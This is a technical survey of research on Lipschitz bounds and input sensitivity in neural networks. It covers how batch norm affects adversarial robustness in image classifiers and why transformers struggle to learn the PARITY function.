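Researchers have also kept a network's Lipschitz constant within a preset limit throughout training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this by constraining the weight matrices after every training step so that none could stretch a vector by more than a set amount. They measured a vector's length by its root mean square, which adjusts for the number of entries.

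They first compared two simple image classifiers that each correctly labelled about 45 per cent of unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8, about 500 times as high. Under attacks of increasing size on 2,000 test pictures, the first network's accuracy declined gradually and stayed above the second's at the larger sizes. The first network initially gave the correct label a lower probability than the second did, but this probability fell slowly as the attacks grew, while the second network's fell sharply.

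Part of the 500-fold difference may be scale, as with the enlarged last layer, and a smaller scale would lower confidence. But scale alone cannot change which pictures an attack of a given length can flip, so the first network's boundaries must also differ for it to be more accurate under attack. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because Newhouse and colleagues also trained the two networks with different optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes of the weights. They used Muon, whose steps have a known spectral norm, for the first network and the more common AdamW for the second.

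Bounding sensitivity reduced accuracy much more in transformers. Newhouse and colleagues trained models with 145 million weights to predict the next piece of a word in text from the internet. An unrestricted baseline was right 39.4 per cent of the time, and a transformer with a sensitivity bound below 10 was right 21.2 per cent of the time. To match the baseline, they had to let each matrix stretch vectors by up to 16, which raised the bound for the whole network to 10²⁶⁴. With a limit of 8 and the same method of trimming, the bound was 10¹³⁴ and the accuracy was 36.2 per cent.

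A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be a useful guarantee, but in practice the network stayed far from its worst case. Over a batch of 393,000 pieces of text, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted baseline. It also trained stably without layer norm, whereas the same design without limits on its weights broke down during training. The results show that a useful provable limit is hard to achieve with current methods of calculation, but not that a good language model has to be anywhere near as steep as its bound. On the much easier task of imitating Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a bound below 2 reached a lower loss than a standard baseline, though that baseline may not have been well tuned.

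### Why attention has no overall limit

Newhouse and colleagues had to alter the transformer before they could calculate any bound, because ordinary self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. A weight matrix stretches large and small inputs by the same factors, but attention computes its scores by multiplying together the vectors at two positions, so the effect of changing one vector depends on how large the others are.

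In an example with single numbers in place of vectors, three positions hold 0, a and −a, and all the weights are 1. The first position's scores are its own number multiplied by each of the three, which are all 0. Each position therefore receives a third of the attention, and the output, which is the average of the three numbers, is 0. If the first number rises from 0 to a tiny δ, the scores become δ², δa and −δa, so attention shifts towards a and away from −a, and the output rises to about δ(1 + 2a²)/3. The output changes 67 times as much as the input when a is 10 and about 6,700 times as much when a is 100, and no single constant bounds this ratio for every a.

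The problem disappears if the inputs have a maximum size, as the embeddings of a bit string do. In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi (2026) derives a bound for this case that doesn't depend on the length of the string. The bound's main term grows with the square of the input size, as in the example, and with the product of the norms of the four matrices that attention uses.

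Emadi also gives an exact formula for how easily attention shifts. Suppose every score may move up or down by at most a small δ. Attention shifts most when the scores of one group of positions rise by δ and all the others fall by δ. If the group holds a share s of the attention, the total change in the shares is 4s(1 − s)δ. The factor 4s(1 − s) is larger the closer s is to one half, where it reaches its maximum of 1. If one position has 90 per cent of the attention, the factor is at most 0.36. At 99 per cent, which is closer to what FIRST requires, it is at most 0.04.

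In three training runs of models with 774 million weights, Emadi found that attention concentrated on fewer positions but mostly stayed sensitive. The average share of the most attended position rose from 0.01 to 0.17, but the median factor stayed above 0.99 in every layer examined, because uneven shares can still divide into two nearly equal groups. Only the minority of positions that gave most of their attention to one place became much less sensitive. The runs covered just the first 2,000 training steps, so attention may change further in a fully trained model.

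The factor describes a worst case in which all the scores change at once. When attention is spread evenly over 101 positions, the factor is nearly 1, but raising one score by δ changes the attention weights by a total of only about 0.02δ. A high factor therefore does little to make attention respond to the single flips that PARITY depends on.

Transformers can still compute gentle functions accurately when their slope is restricted. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) redesigned attention so that each layer takes a limited step downhill on a smooth function, which keeps the network from magnifying changes to the vector it is processing. They proved that such transformers can approximate, as closely as desired, any function that also doesn't magnify these changes and that responds to the rest of the text at a bounded rate. The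 proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### The law of robustness

A low slope may also require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks that fit their training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, which means that they have partly memorized the noise. They proved that with N training examples of d numbers each and P weights, such a network must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

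√(N · d / P)

This formula omits constants and logarithms. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each. By the formula, a network with 60,000 weights, one per picture, would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28, and the minimum would fall to 1 only at about 47 million weights. So fitting the data smoothly takes d times as many weights as just fitting it, where d is the number of pixels, here 784.

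The proof begins with a single function whose Lipschitz constant is L. In high dimensions, a function with a small L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it can't be close to 1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. If the labels are random, the chance that it fits all N of them is at most about exp(−Nd/L²). A network with P weights can compute only about exp(P) noticeably different functions, so it is very unlikely that any of them with Lipschitz constant L fits the labels unless P is at least about Nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

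About Nd weights are also enough. Random points in high dimensions lie far apart, so a function can have a smooth bump at each training example, with a height that matches the example's label, and be zero elsewhere. Storing the position and label of every example takes N(d + 1) numbers.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The inputs must follow a distribution in which functions with a low slope are nearly constant (isoperimetry), or a mixture of such distributions. The network's output must vary smoothly with its weights, and the weights must not be enormous. Bubeck and Sellke show that the limit on the weights is necessary for networks of three or more layers. Finally, the labels must contain noise, since otherwise a small, smooth network might fit them perfectly. PARITY's labels contain none, so the theorem sets no minimum slope for a network that computes it.

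It is uncertain whether the law explains why real classifiers are fragile. Bubeck and Sellke compared it with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million weights. The law predicts 1 to 10 million, assuming that the digits vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, it predicts at least 10 to 100 billion weights, while the networks trained for robustness at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative, and note that the law does not apply if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise.

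*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the earlier condition on the inputs and requires only that they have a limited size. The minimum slope is then of the order of N^(1/d), whatever the number of weights. Intuitively, more examples in the same space must lie closer together, and close neighbours with different labels force a steep slope. The result matters mainly when d is small. For 60,000 examples, N^(1/d) is about 3 if d is 10 but only 1.01 if d is 784. Other later work extends the law to the loss functions common in classification.

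The law concerns the training examples, and a network that fits them smoothly may still do badly on new ones. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for squared error under attack. Suppose the label noise has variance 0.25, and a network with Lipschitz constant 1 fits every training label exactly. An attack of length 0.1 can move the network's output by at most 0.1, so its squared error on the training data is at most 0.01. On new data, no network can average below 0.25, even without an attack, because it can't predict the noise. The network would therefore look robust in training, but its average error on new data would be at least 25 times as large.

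## Batch normalization and fragile image classifiers, from 2019

Tsuzuku and colleagues found that batch norm can cancel limits on a network's weights. Batch norm may therefore itself make image classifiers fragile. In 2019, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues tested this in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* by training the same networks with and without it.

### Dividing by a small spread

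During training, batch norm subtracts each activation's mean over a batch of pictures, then divides by its spread. If a batch has two pictures and an activation is 5.00 for one and 5.02 for the other, subtracting the mean leaves −0.01 and 0.01. Dividing by the spread of 0.01 gives −1 and 1, so the difference becomes a hundred times as large. If the activations were 4 and 6, the spread would be 1 and the difference would stay the same.

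Multiplying the weights behind this activation by ten would give 50.0 and 50.2. The spread would be 0.1 and the outputs would again be −1 and 1, which is how batch norm cancels the effect of limiting the weights.

Finally, the layer multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. A scale of 0.01 would undo the magnification in the example, so batch norm makes a steep response easy to produce but doesn't force one.

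### The same networks with and without batch norm

Galloway and colleagues mostly used VGG, a family of image networks, because it was designed without batch norm and leaving it out would not break the design. They attacked the trained networks with projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step of Goodfellow and colleagues many times while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. They also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the rescaled pixels. The table shows the percentage of pictures labelled correctly. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five.

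| Pictures and network | Batch norm | Unaltered | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8-layer VGG | no | 92.6 | 83.6 | 27.1 |
| SVHN, 8-layer VGG | yes | 94.5 | 78.1 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | no | 87.9 | 79 | 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | yes | 88.7 | 73 | 35.7 |
| ImageNet, 16-layer VGG | no | 90.4 | 60.7 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, 16-layer VGG | yes | 91.5 | 65.4 | 22.0 |

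The ImageNet comparison used four pairs of pretrained VGG networks, one with batch norm and one without in each pair. Batch norm raised accuracy on unaltered images by about 1 point in every pair, but lowered it under adversarial attack by 8.5 to 11 points. On images with random noise, batch norm raised accuracy in three pairs, by up to 4.7 points, and lowered it by 0.4 points in the fourth.

Batch norm also had mixed effects on accuracy when CIFAR-10 pictures had everyday corruptions. It lowered accuracy for every kind of noise at every intensity, and under Gaussian noise it cut the accuracy of a 13-layer VGG from 64.5 to 43.6 per cent. But in a larger network of another design, it raised accuracy by 4.9 points on pictures with altered contrast and 2.8 points on those with added snow.

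Galloway and colleagues also tested attacks built on one ImageNet network against another, with mixed results. When the attack came from an 11-layer network without batch norm, the 16-layer network with batch norm gave the correct top label more often than its counterpart without, 49.6 against 43.8 per cent of the time. When the attack came from an 11-layer network with batch norm, the order was reversed, at 54.1 against 61.6 per cent. Galloway and colleagues considered these results consistent with their direct attacks, but a transferred attack seems to work best on a network that resembles its source, so the results are weak evidence about which kind of network is more fragile.

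Replacing batch norm with weight decay greatly improved a small network's accuracy under attack. Galloway and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 to 84 pixels across and trained a network with two hidden layers. With batch norm on one layer and no weight decay, it labelled 98.3 per cent of the unaltered digits correctly, but 6.1 per cent under attack. With weight decay instead of batch norm, it scored 97.0 and 87.9 per cent. With both, it scored 93.3 and 65.1 per cent.

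Weight decay also removed the effect of picture size. The network without weight decay became easier to attack as the digits were enlarged, even when it had no batch norm. When weight decay was added to the network without batch norm, accuracy under attack was 87.9 per cent at both 56 and 84 pixels across. The larger pictures were enlargements of the same digits, so the test doesn't cover pictures that contain more detail.

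### What networks learn with batch norm

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) confirmed the main result in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. They compared nine pairs of networks, with and without batch norm, on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They tested each pair under four attacks, and accuracy was lower with batch norm in all 36 comparisons. For ResNet50, a common 50-layer classifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one attack was 29.2 per cent without batch norm and 9.2 per cent with it.

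Benz and colleagues attribute this to the patterns a network learns to use. Some patterns in a picture, such as the outline of an animal, survive small changes to the pixels. Other patterns are fragile: they predict the label on ordinary pictures, but a tiny change can reverse them. Benz and colleagues built a training set in which only the fragile patterns predicted the label. A network without batch norm stayed at 10 per cent accuracy, the level of guessing, while the same network with batch norm began to learn after about 25 passes through the data.

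In another training set, the robust and fragile patterns indicated different labels. Without batch norm, the network's predictions matched the robust patterns throughout training. With batch norm, they matched the robust patterns about 80 per cent of the time early in training, then switched to matching the fragile ones. This suggests that much of the harm comes from the patterns batch norm helps a network learn.

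The case against batch norm is less clear under adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked pictures. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that batch norm makes this training less effective when clean and attacked pictures are mixed, because both are normalized with the same mean and spread. Using separate batch norm layers for each kind removed most of the problem. When Benz and colleagues trained only on attacked pictures, batch norm made no difference to robustness.

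Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked ImageNet pictures. Removing batch norm from ResNet50 raised accuracy on clean pictures from 59.3 to 74.1 per cent, and under attack from 13.6 to about 23 per cent. Against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, accuracy rose less, from 6.2 to 9.4 per cent. The new network also standardized its weights, dividing each row of a weight matrix by its own spread, so batch norm was not the only difference between the two networks. Because the training mixed clean and attacked pictures, the gains may also come more from avoiding the problem of shared statistics than from avoiding magnification by division.

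Batch norm layers can even supply some robustness. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, took networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and retrained only the batch norm layers on adversarially altered ones. The networks became moderately robust, although all their other weights were unchanged. Training only the batch norm layers in a network with random weights gave no meaningful robustness. The layers can apparently strengthen useful patterns and weaken harmful ones, but only if the network's other weights already compute useful patterns.

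In *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zeise and Vlaar study the same question by varying how the batch norm layers are optimized during partial adversarial training. According to Vlaar, these layers typically hold less than 0.2 per cent of a model's trainable parameters.

### Exponential growth with depth

A network usually contains many normalization layers, and their magnifications can multiply. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even though every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1. For a suitable choice of weights in a network of m layers,

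Lipschitz constant ≥ C · e^(am)

where C and a are positive numbers that don't depend on m. The product of the layers' spectral norms is 1 for such a network, however deep it is, because that product leaves out the normalization.

The theorem treats a whole batch as the input, a table with one row per picture and one column per activation. Each layer multiplies the rows by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them without changing their lengths, and then divides every column by its own length. This division is the only non-linear step, so any magnification must come from it.

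The proof compares two nearly equal batches. One is rank-deficient, meaning at least one column is an exact weighted sum of the others, and the other is almost rank-deficient. A small example shows what happens to them. The numbers are direct calculations, not taken from the paper, and include the small constant that real networks add before dividing.

Batch A contains one picture with activations (1, 1) and another with (δ, −δ), where δ is a billionth. Batch B contains pictures with activations (1, 1) and (0, 0). The two columns of B are identical, so B is rank-deficient, while the columns of A differ very slightly.

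The first layer rotates every row by 45 degrees, which replaces the two activations with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. In both batches, the first picture becomes (1.41, 0). The other picture becomes (0, 0.0000000014) in A and stays at (0, 0) in B. The rotation moves the whole difference between the batches into the second column, where large numbers no longer mask it.

The layer then adds 0.00001 to each column's squared length and divides the column by the square root of the sum. This multiplies the tiny column in A by about 316. The weights in the remaining layers leave the rows unchanged, so each of those layers only repeats the division. The entry that distinguishes the two batches changes as follows.

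| After layer | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000045 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.00014 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0 |

Four layers magnified the difference about 700 million times, although no weight matrix stretched anything. With one more layer, a starting difference about 300 times smaller could still grow to near 1. Without the added constant, a single layer could turn an arbitrarily small difference into a large one.

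Soleymani and colleagues prove the general result with a measure of how evenly a batch spreads over all directions, which is 0 for a rank-deficient batch and 1 for a perfectly even one. If a batch has a positive value but is still uneven, some rotation makes the next layer multiply that value by at least a fixed factor greater than 1. A batch that starts with an exponentially small value can therefore become nearly even after m layers, while its rank-deficient neighbour stays rank-deficient because rotating the rows and rescaling the columns never makes redundant columns independent. Every nearly even batch is at least a fixed distance from every rank-deficient one, so the two neighbouring batches produce outputs that are far apart.

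The same pair of batches shows that the Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights also grows exponentially with depth, even when no weight matrix has a norm above 1. Soleymani and colleagues fix the input and use the two batches, suitably scaled, as alternative weight matrices for the first layer. The two networks have almost the same weights but very different outputs.

Both results extend to batch norm with mean subtraction and to networks that replace negative numbers with zero. For these networks, the construction first adds 2 to every activation, so there are no negative numbers to replace. The extension therefore shows that such networks can also be this steep, but it doesn't show that replacing negative numbers contributes to the steepness.

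These results describe the worst case. The magnification that Soleymani and colleagues computed for their constructed pair of batches grew exponentially with depth, but for batches that differed by random Gaussian noise, the median and 95th percentile stayed nearly flat.

### Noise inside and outside a picture's own subspace

Soleymani and colleagues used the theorem to predict how batch norm would affect two kinds of noise in pictures. They treat a picture as a table of pixel values and split it into simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. A few of these patterns account for most of a typical picture, so the table is close to rank-deficient. Noise that only makes the existing patterns stronger or weaker stays within the picture's subspace. Independent noise on every pixel adds new patterns, and they expected batch norm to magnify these much more than changes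 to the existing ones.

The researchers tested this with small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of 28-by-28-pixel clothing images, and with a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10. All kinds of noise had the same average strength per pixel before the researchers clipped the pixels to their legal range. In their plots, accuracy, confidence and margins generally held up longer under noise within the subspace than under pixel noise. In one example, noise within the subspace made a 5 look more like an 8 to a human, but the network still classified it correctly with high confidence. Barely visible pixel noise caused the network to choose a wrong label.

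They also added the same random column of numbers to every column of a picture, or the same random row to every row. This adds at most one new pattern, and it often left the measures of rank unchanged or lowered them. Yet it did much more damage than noise within the subspace. An increase in rank therefore doesn't fully explain the damage, although the result fits the broader idea that directions new to the picture are harmful.

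Part of the result on digits may have a simpler explanation. Noise within the subspace could be easier for any network to handle than pixel noise. If a row of pixels at the edge is entirely black, noise within the subspace leaves it black, whereas pixel noise adds speckles.

Comparing networks with and without batch norm gives more direct evidence. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks with batch norm often stayed accurate at very low noise, then lost accuracy abruptly once the noise passed a moderate level. Matching networks without it usually lost accuracy more gradually. This agrees with Galloway and colleagues' noise results on small images, but it doesn't show that the mechanism in the theorem is the cause.

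### Stored statistics and a single picture

The main objection to applying the theorem to image classifiers is that batch norm works differently once training is over. A classifier in use may receive one picture at a time, so it normally relies on a mean μ and a spread σ stored during training. With w for the weights behind an activation, x for their input, and g and b for the learned scale and shift, the layer computes

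g · (w·x − μ)/σ + b = (g/σ)w·x + (b − gμ/σ)

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with weights (g/σ)w and a different added constant. A trained classifier with batch norm therefore computes the same function as some network without it. Its fragility on a single picture must come from the combined weights that training produced, not from dividing by a quantity that depends on the picture.

The theorem's limit applies only to w. If w has length 1 and g is 1 and the stored spread is 0.01, then the combined weights have length 100. The ordinary product bound includes this increase because it is calculated from the combined weights.

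Part of the mechanism can still operate in this form. If the four-layer network in the example had stored the column lengths of batch A, it would magnify a change in that one direction about 700 million times for every picture, even with no batch present. A trained network could be fragile in the same way along directions in which its training pictures hardly varied, such as the black corners of MNIST digits, unless the learned scales cancelled the effect. The theorem doesn't show that trained networks have such directions, and its proof is about the rank of a batch, so it doesn't directly apply to the rank of one picture.

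Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, tested what the stored statistics contribute. They suspected that attacks shift the activations so far that the stored values no longer fit. They replaced these values with the mean and spread of the attacked batch, usually 128 pictures, without retraining. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the attack limits differ between datasets.

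| Pictures | Unaltered, stored | Unaltered, current batch | Attacked, stored | Attacked, current batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 99.1 | 7.7 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 63.5 | 4.4 | 19.0 |

The theorem concerns networks that use the current batch's statistics, but in these experiments those networks were the more robust ones. The theorem therefore can't by itself explain the fragility that Galloway and colleagues measured, though their result doesn't contradict it, since the theorem needs only one bad pair of batches to be true. Using the current batch is also of limited use as a remedy. Every picture in the batch was attacked at once, and a single attacked picture among 127 clean ones would move the batch's statistics much less. With very small batches, the method's accuracy collapsed.

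### Layer norm

Layer norm recalculates the spread for every vector, both in training and in use, so the objection about stored statistics doesn't apply to it.

The evidence on whether layer norm makes image classifiers fragile is mixed. In all seven comparisons by Benz and colleagues, networks were less accurate under attack with layer norm than without normalization. On ImageNet, for example, ResNet50's accuracy under attack fell from 28.0 to 17.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, Awais and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy under attack with layer norm (30.1 per cent) than without normalization (29.0 per cent). But their network without normalization was a weak baseline, with only 82.9 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with 89.4 per cent for the network with layer norm.

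The exponential theorem doesn't carry over directly to layer norm, which divides rows rather than columns. Without mean subtraction, layer norm gives every vector the same length. An orthogonal weight matrix preserves that length, so the next division changes nothing. Repeated magnification requires another step that removes most of the vector before the division. Mean subtraction can do this. If the weights produce nearly equal activations, such as 5.00 and 5.02, subtracting the mean removes almost all of the vector, and the division enlarges what is left.

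## Why transformers struggle with parity, 2020 to 2023

PARITY is easy to compute by reading a string one bit at a time, starting with "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. A recurrent network can work this way because it reads a string in order and updates a small internal memory after each symbol. A transformer processes all positions at once, so it has no running record unless it writes out intermediate results. In experiments from 2020 onwards, recurrent networks learned PARITY and generalized to much longer strings than they were trained on, while transformers mostly failed.

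### Experiments on longer strings

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, trained small networks on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 bits, each with an even number of ones. After every bit, the network had to predict which symbols could come next. "End of string" was possible only if the number of ones so far was even, so the network in effect had to report the parity at every step. A string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

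Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 bits in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. The networks had to give only one answer per string. The researchers reported each type of network's best result from ten random starting points, and for transformers they also tried five ways of encoding positions. The table shows the results, in per cent, for transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common recurrent type.

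| Experiment | Test lengths | Transformer | LSTM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | 2–50, as in training | 68.7 | 100 | near 0 |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | 52–100 | 0.0 | 100 | near 0 |
| Delétang and colleagues | 41–500 | 52.0 | 100 | 50 |

Delétang and colleagues also examined the internal states of a simple recurrent network that had learned PARITY. The states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last bit read. The network had therefore learned the bit-by-bit method, although two states would have been enough.

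Delétang and colleagues suggested that transformers fail at parity on longer strings because these contain positions that never occurred in training, which produce unfamiliar activations. This may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues tested failed on nearly a third of the strings within the training lengths. Delétang and colleagues also found that transformers scored 96.4 per cent at the same unfamiliar lengths on a task that depends only on whether the first and last symbols match, so its sensitivity is 2 at any length.

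Transformers can need position information to compute PARITY, even though PARITY doesn't depend on the order of the bits. In the transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. If the network has no position vectors and the string is all ones, every position holds the same vector, and any weighted average of them is that same vector. The output is therefore identical after every bit, while the correct parity alternates.

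### Why a single bit has little influence

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave a mathematical reason to expect transformers to struggle with parity. If every component of a transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant over the inputs it receives, flipping one of n input bits can change the final output by at most order 1/n.

To see why, suppose the weights stay fixed and someone flips bit i. Before the first layer, only the vector at position i changes. The vectors and weights have limited sizes, so no attention score can be larger than some number A or smaller than −A. Position i gets the largest possible share of the attention if its score is A and all the others are −A, which gives

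share of position i ≤ e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A)) ≤ e^(2A) / (n − 1)

At every other position, the weighted average therefore changes by an amount of order 1/n. The flip can also shift some attention by changing the score of position i, but position i receives a share of order 1/n both before and after the flip, so this effect is also of order 1/n. The rest of the layer magnifies the change by at most a constant factor.

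In the next layer, the vector at position i may differ a lot, but it still has a share of order 1/n. The other vectors hold most of the attention, but each has changed by only about 1/n. Their combined effect is again of order 1/n, and this remains true through any fixed number of layers. If the network reads its answer at a position other than i, then

change in output from one flip ≤ C/n

where C depends on the weights and the number of layers, but not on the length of the string.

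For PARITY, this means that the network's confidence must fall as strings get longer. Suppose a positive output means "even" and a negative one means "odd". Two strings that differ in one bit need outputs on opposite sides of zero, but their outputs can differ by at most C/n. If C is 10 and the strings have 100 bits, the outputs could be 0.05 and −0.05, which give the right answer a probability of 51.2 per cent. With 1,000 bits, outputs of 0.005 and −0.005 give it 50.1 per cent. Hahn concludes that the loss on PARITY approaches that of random guessing as strings get longer.

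A recurrent network avoids this limit because flipping a bit switches its memory from "even" to "odd", and that difference remains however many bits follow.

The bound limits a transformer's confidence but not its accuracy, since an output of 0.005 still has the right sign. Hahn proved that accuracy must also fail for a simplified transformer in which each attention head (one of several attention calculations in a layer) attends only to the highest-scoring position. Fixing a small fraction of the bits at suitable values can restrict where the heads attend, so that the output depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping any of the other unfixed bits then changes the parity without changing the output. Hahn noted that the method works for any function that is "sufficiently sensitive". Proving equally strong limits for ordinary attention would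 settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

### Why the same bound makes FIRST look hard

FIRST also changes its answer when a single bit flips, so the bound implies that a transformer's confidence on FIRST should fade too. But as Hahn and Rofin point out, transformers learn such functions well.

The bound is misleading here because C can be very large. Suppose the first position has an attention score of c and the other n − 1 positions have scores of 0. The first position's share of the attention is then e^c/(e^c + n − 1), which is one half when c is the natural logarithm of n − 1. This value of c is about 4.6 for 101 positions and only doubles, to about 9.2, for 10,001. A transformer can therefore compute FIRST confidently at any practical length with moderately large weights.

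PARITY can't benefit in the same way, because every one of the n bits affects its output, and more attention to one bit leaves less for the others. Hahn's bound limits the influence of each bit separately, so it doesn't distinguish a function with one influential bit from one with n. The bounds that Hahn and Rofin proved in 2024 do, because they use sensitivity, which adds up the effects of all the bits.

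Diluted attention can still make transformers fail on FIRST, the task of deciding whether a bit string starts with 1. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, trained transformers on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits and tested them on strings of 1,000 bits. Accuracy was imperfect, and the transformers trained on 10-bit strings did barely better than guessing. Their explanation is that training makes the first position's attention score large enough for the training strings, but on longer strings the other positions together outweigh it.

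Multiplying all attention scores by log n fixed the problem, and every network then reached perfect accuracy on 1,000 bits. The same change helped English-to-Vietnamese translation when the training sentences had at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the test sentences were longer. The BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, rose from 11.4 to 12.4. When the training and test sentences had similar lengths, the change made no significant difference.

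### A transformer for PARITY built by hand

Chiang and Cholak also set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes PARITY perfectly at every input length. The network adds a start symbol at position 0 and outputs its answer at that position. Let n be the number of positions, including the start symbol, and k the number of ones.

The first layer attends equally to all n positions, which gives it k/n, where k is the number of ones, and 1/n, the average of an entry that is 1 for the start symbol and 0 elsewhere. The vector at each position i also contains i/n. By comparing i/n with k/n, the layer can write a mark of size 1/n at position k and 0 at every other position, so the mark's position encodes the number of ones.

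The second layer only has to find out whether the marked position is odd or even. The position vectors contain an entry that alternates between 1 and −1, which allows one attention head to favour odd positions and another to favour even ones. Each head averages the marks, and the network subtracts the even result from the odd one. The answer is positive if k is odd and negative if it is even. If n is even, its size is

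2 · tanh(c) / n²

where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions.

For the string 10110 with c = 1, n is 6, counting the start symbol. The string has three ones, so the first layer marks position 3 with 1/6. The head that gives more weight to odd positions puts 0.294 of its attention on position 3, and the other head puts 0.040 there. The difference multiplied by 1/6 is 0.042, so the network correctly answers "odd".

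Chiang and Cholak built the network and confirmed that it was right on strings of up to 1,000 bits. However, as Hahn's bound requires, its confidence falls as the strings get longer. With 999 bits and c still 1, the output is 0.0000015 or −0.0000015, which gives the right answer a probability of 50.00004 per cent.

Layer norm can remove this weakness if its constant ε is zero. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that keeps the output s, includes −s, and sets all other entries to zero. With just these two entries, dividing by their spread turns 0.0000015 and −0.0000015 into 1 and −1. A final weight can then raise the confidence as high as desired for strings of any length. The method works for any transformer that already gives the right answers.

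This is consistent with Hahn's bound, which assumes a finite Lipschitz constant that layer norm lacks when ε is zero. With ε at 0.00001, a common setting, the same division gives only about 0.0005 and −0.0005. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, the loss still grew with length when ε was positive but stayed constant when ε was zero. All the implementations they knew of use a positive ε.

### A small change to one weight

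The construction depends on very precise weights. One weight helps compute k/n, and its correct value is 1. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight and kept the others fixed, the network's accuracy and loss swung rapidly between good and bad values.

In the version without layer norm, changing the weight from 1 to w moves the network's mark from position k, the number of ones, to wk. If wk falls between two positions, both receive part of the mark, and the nearer one receives more. A random string of 999 bits has about 500 ones, so raising w to 1.002 moves the mark by about one position. This switches the mark between odd and even, so the network gets nearly every such string wrong. At 1.004 the mark moves by about two positions, and nearly every answer is right again.

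The mark must stay within half a position of k, so the error in the weight must be less than 1/(2k). This limit is 0.01 for a string with 50 ones and 0.001 for a string with 500. The input bits are exact, so this is brittleness to changes in the weights.

Chiang and Cholak then tried to train transformers to compute PARITY, using the same number of layers and heads and the same position vectors as the hand-built network. Training failed with these settings and with many others. They suggest that the rapid swings help to explain why, because even near the solution, the slope of the loss is a poor guide to reaching it. But they varied only one weight in one construction, so it is unclear whether other PARITY transformers are equally fragile.

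### A preference for functions of low sensitivity

Researchers have also studied which functions transformers compute when nothing requires them to compute PARITY. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) first measured the average sensitivity of the functions computed by untrained transformers and LSTMs with random weights, mostly on 20-bit strings.

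With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity. LSTMs had much higher sensitivity, though still less than the n/2 expected of a random function. With the smaller random weights normally used to start training, both had low sensitivity, and transformers had lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

Five-bit strings are short enough to check directly whether a random network computes PARITY. There are about 4.3 billion Boolean functions of five bits, so a function chosen at random is very unlikely to be PARITY. About one in 30,000 of 10 million random LSTMs computed it, but none of 10 million random transformers did.

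Bhattamishra and colleagues say the reason is not entirely clear. They noticed that transformers with large random weights behave much like Hahn's simplified transformers, in which each head attends to a single position. The simplified transformers can compute only functions of low average sensitivity, which may be part of the explanation.

Transformers' bias toward low-sensitivity functions persisted after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings, each with a random label, until the networks fitted every label. There are about a trillion 40-bit strings, so the training data left nearly all of the function undetermined. Both types of network learned gradually more sensitive functions, but the transformers ended up with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

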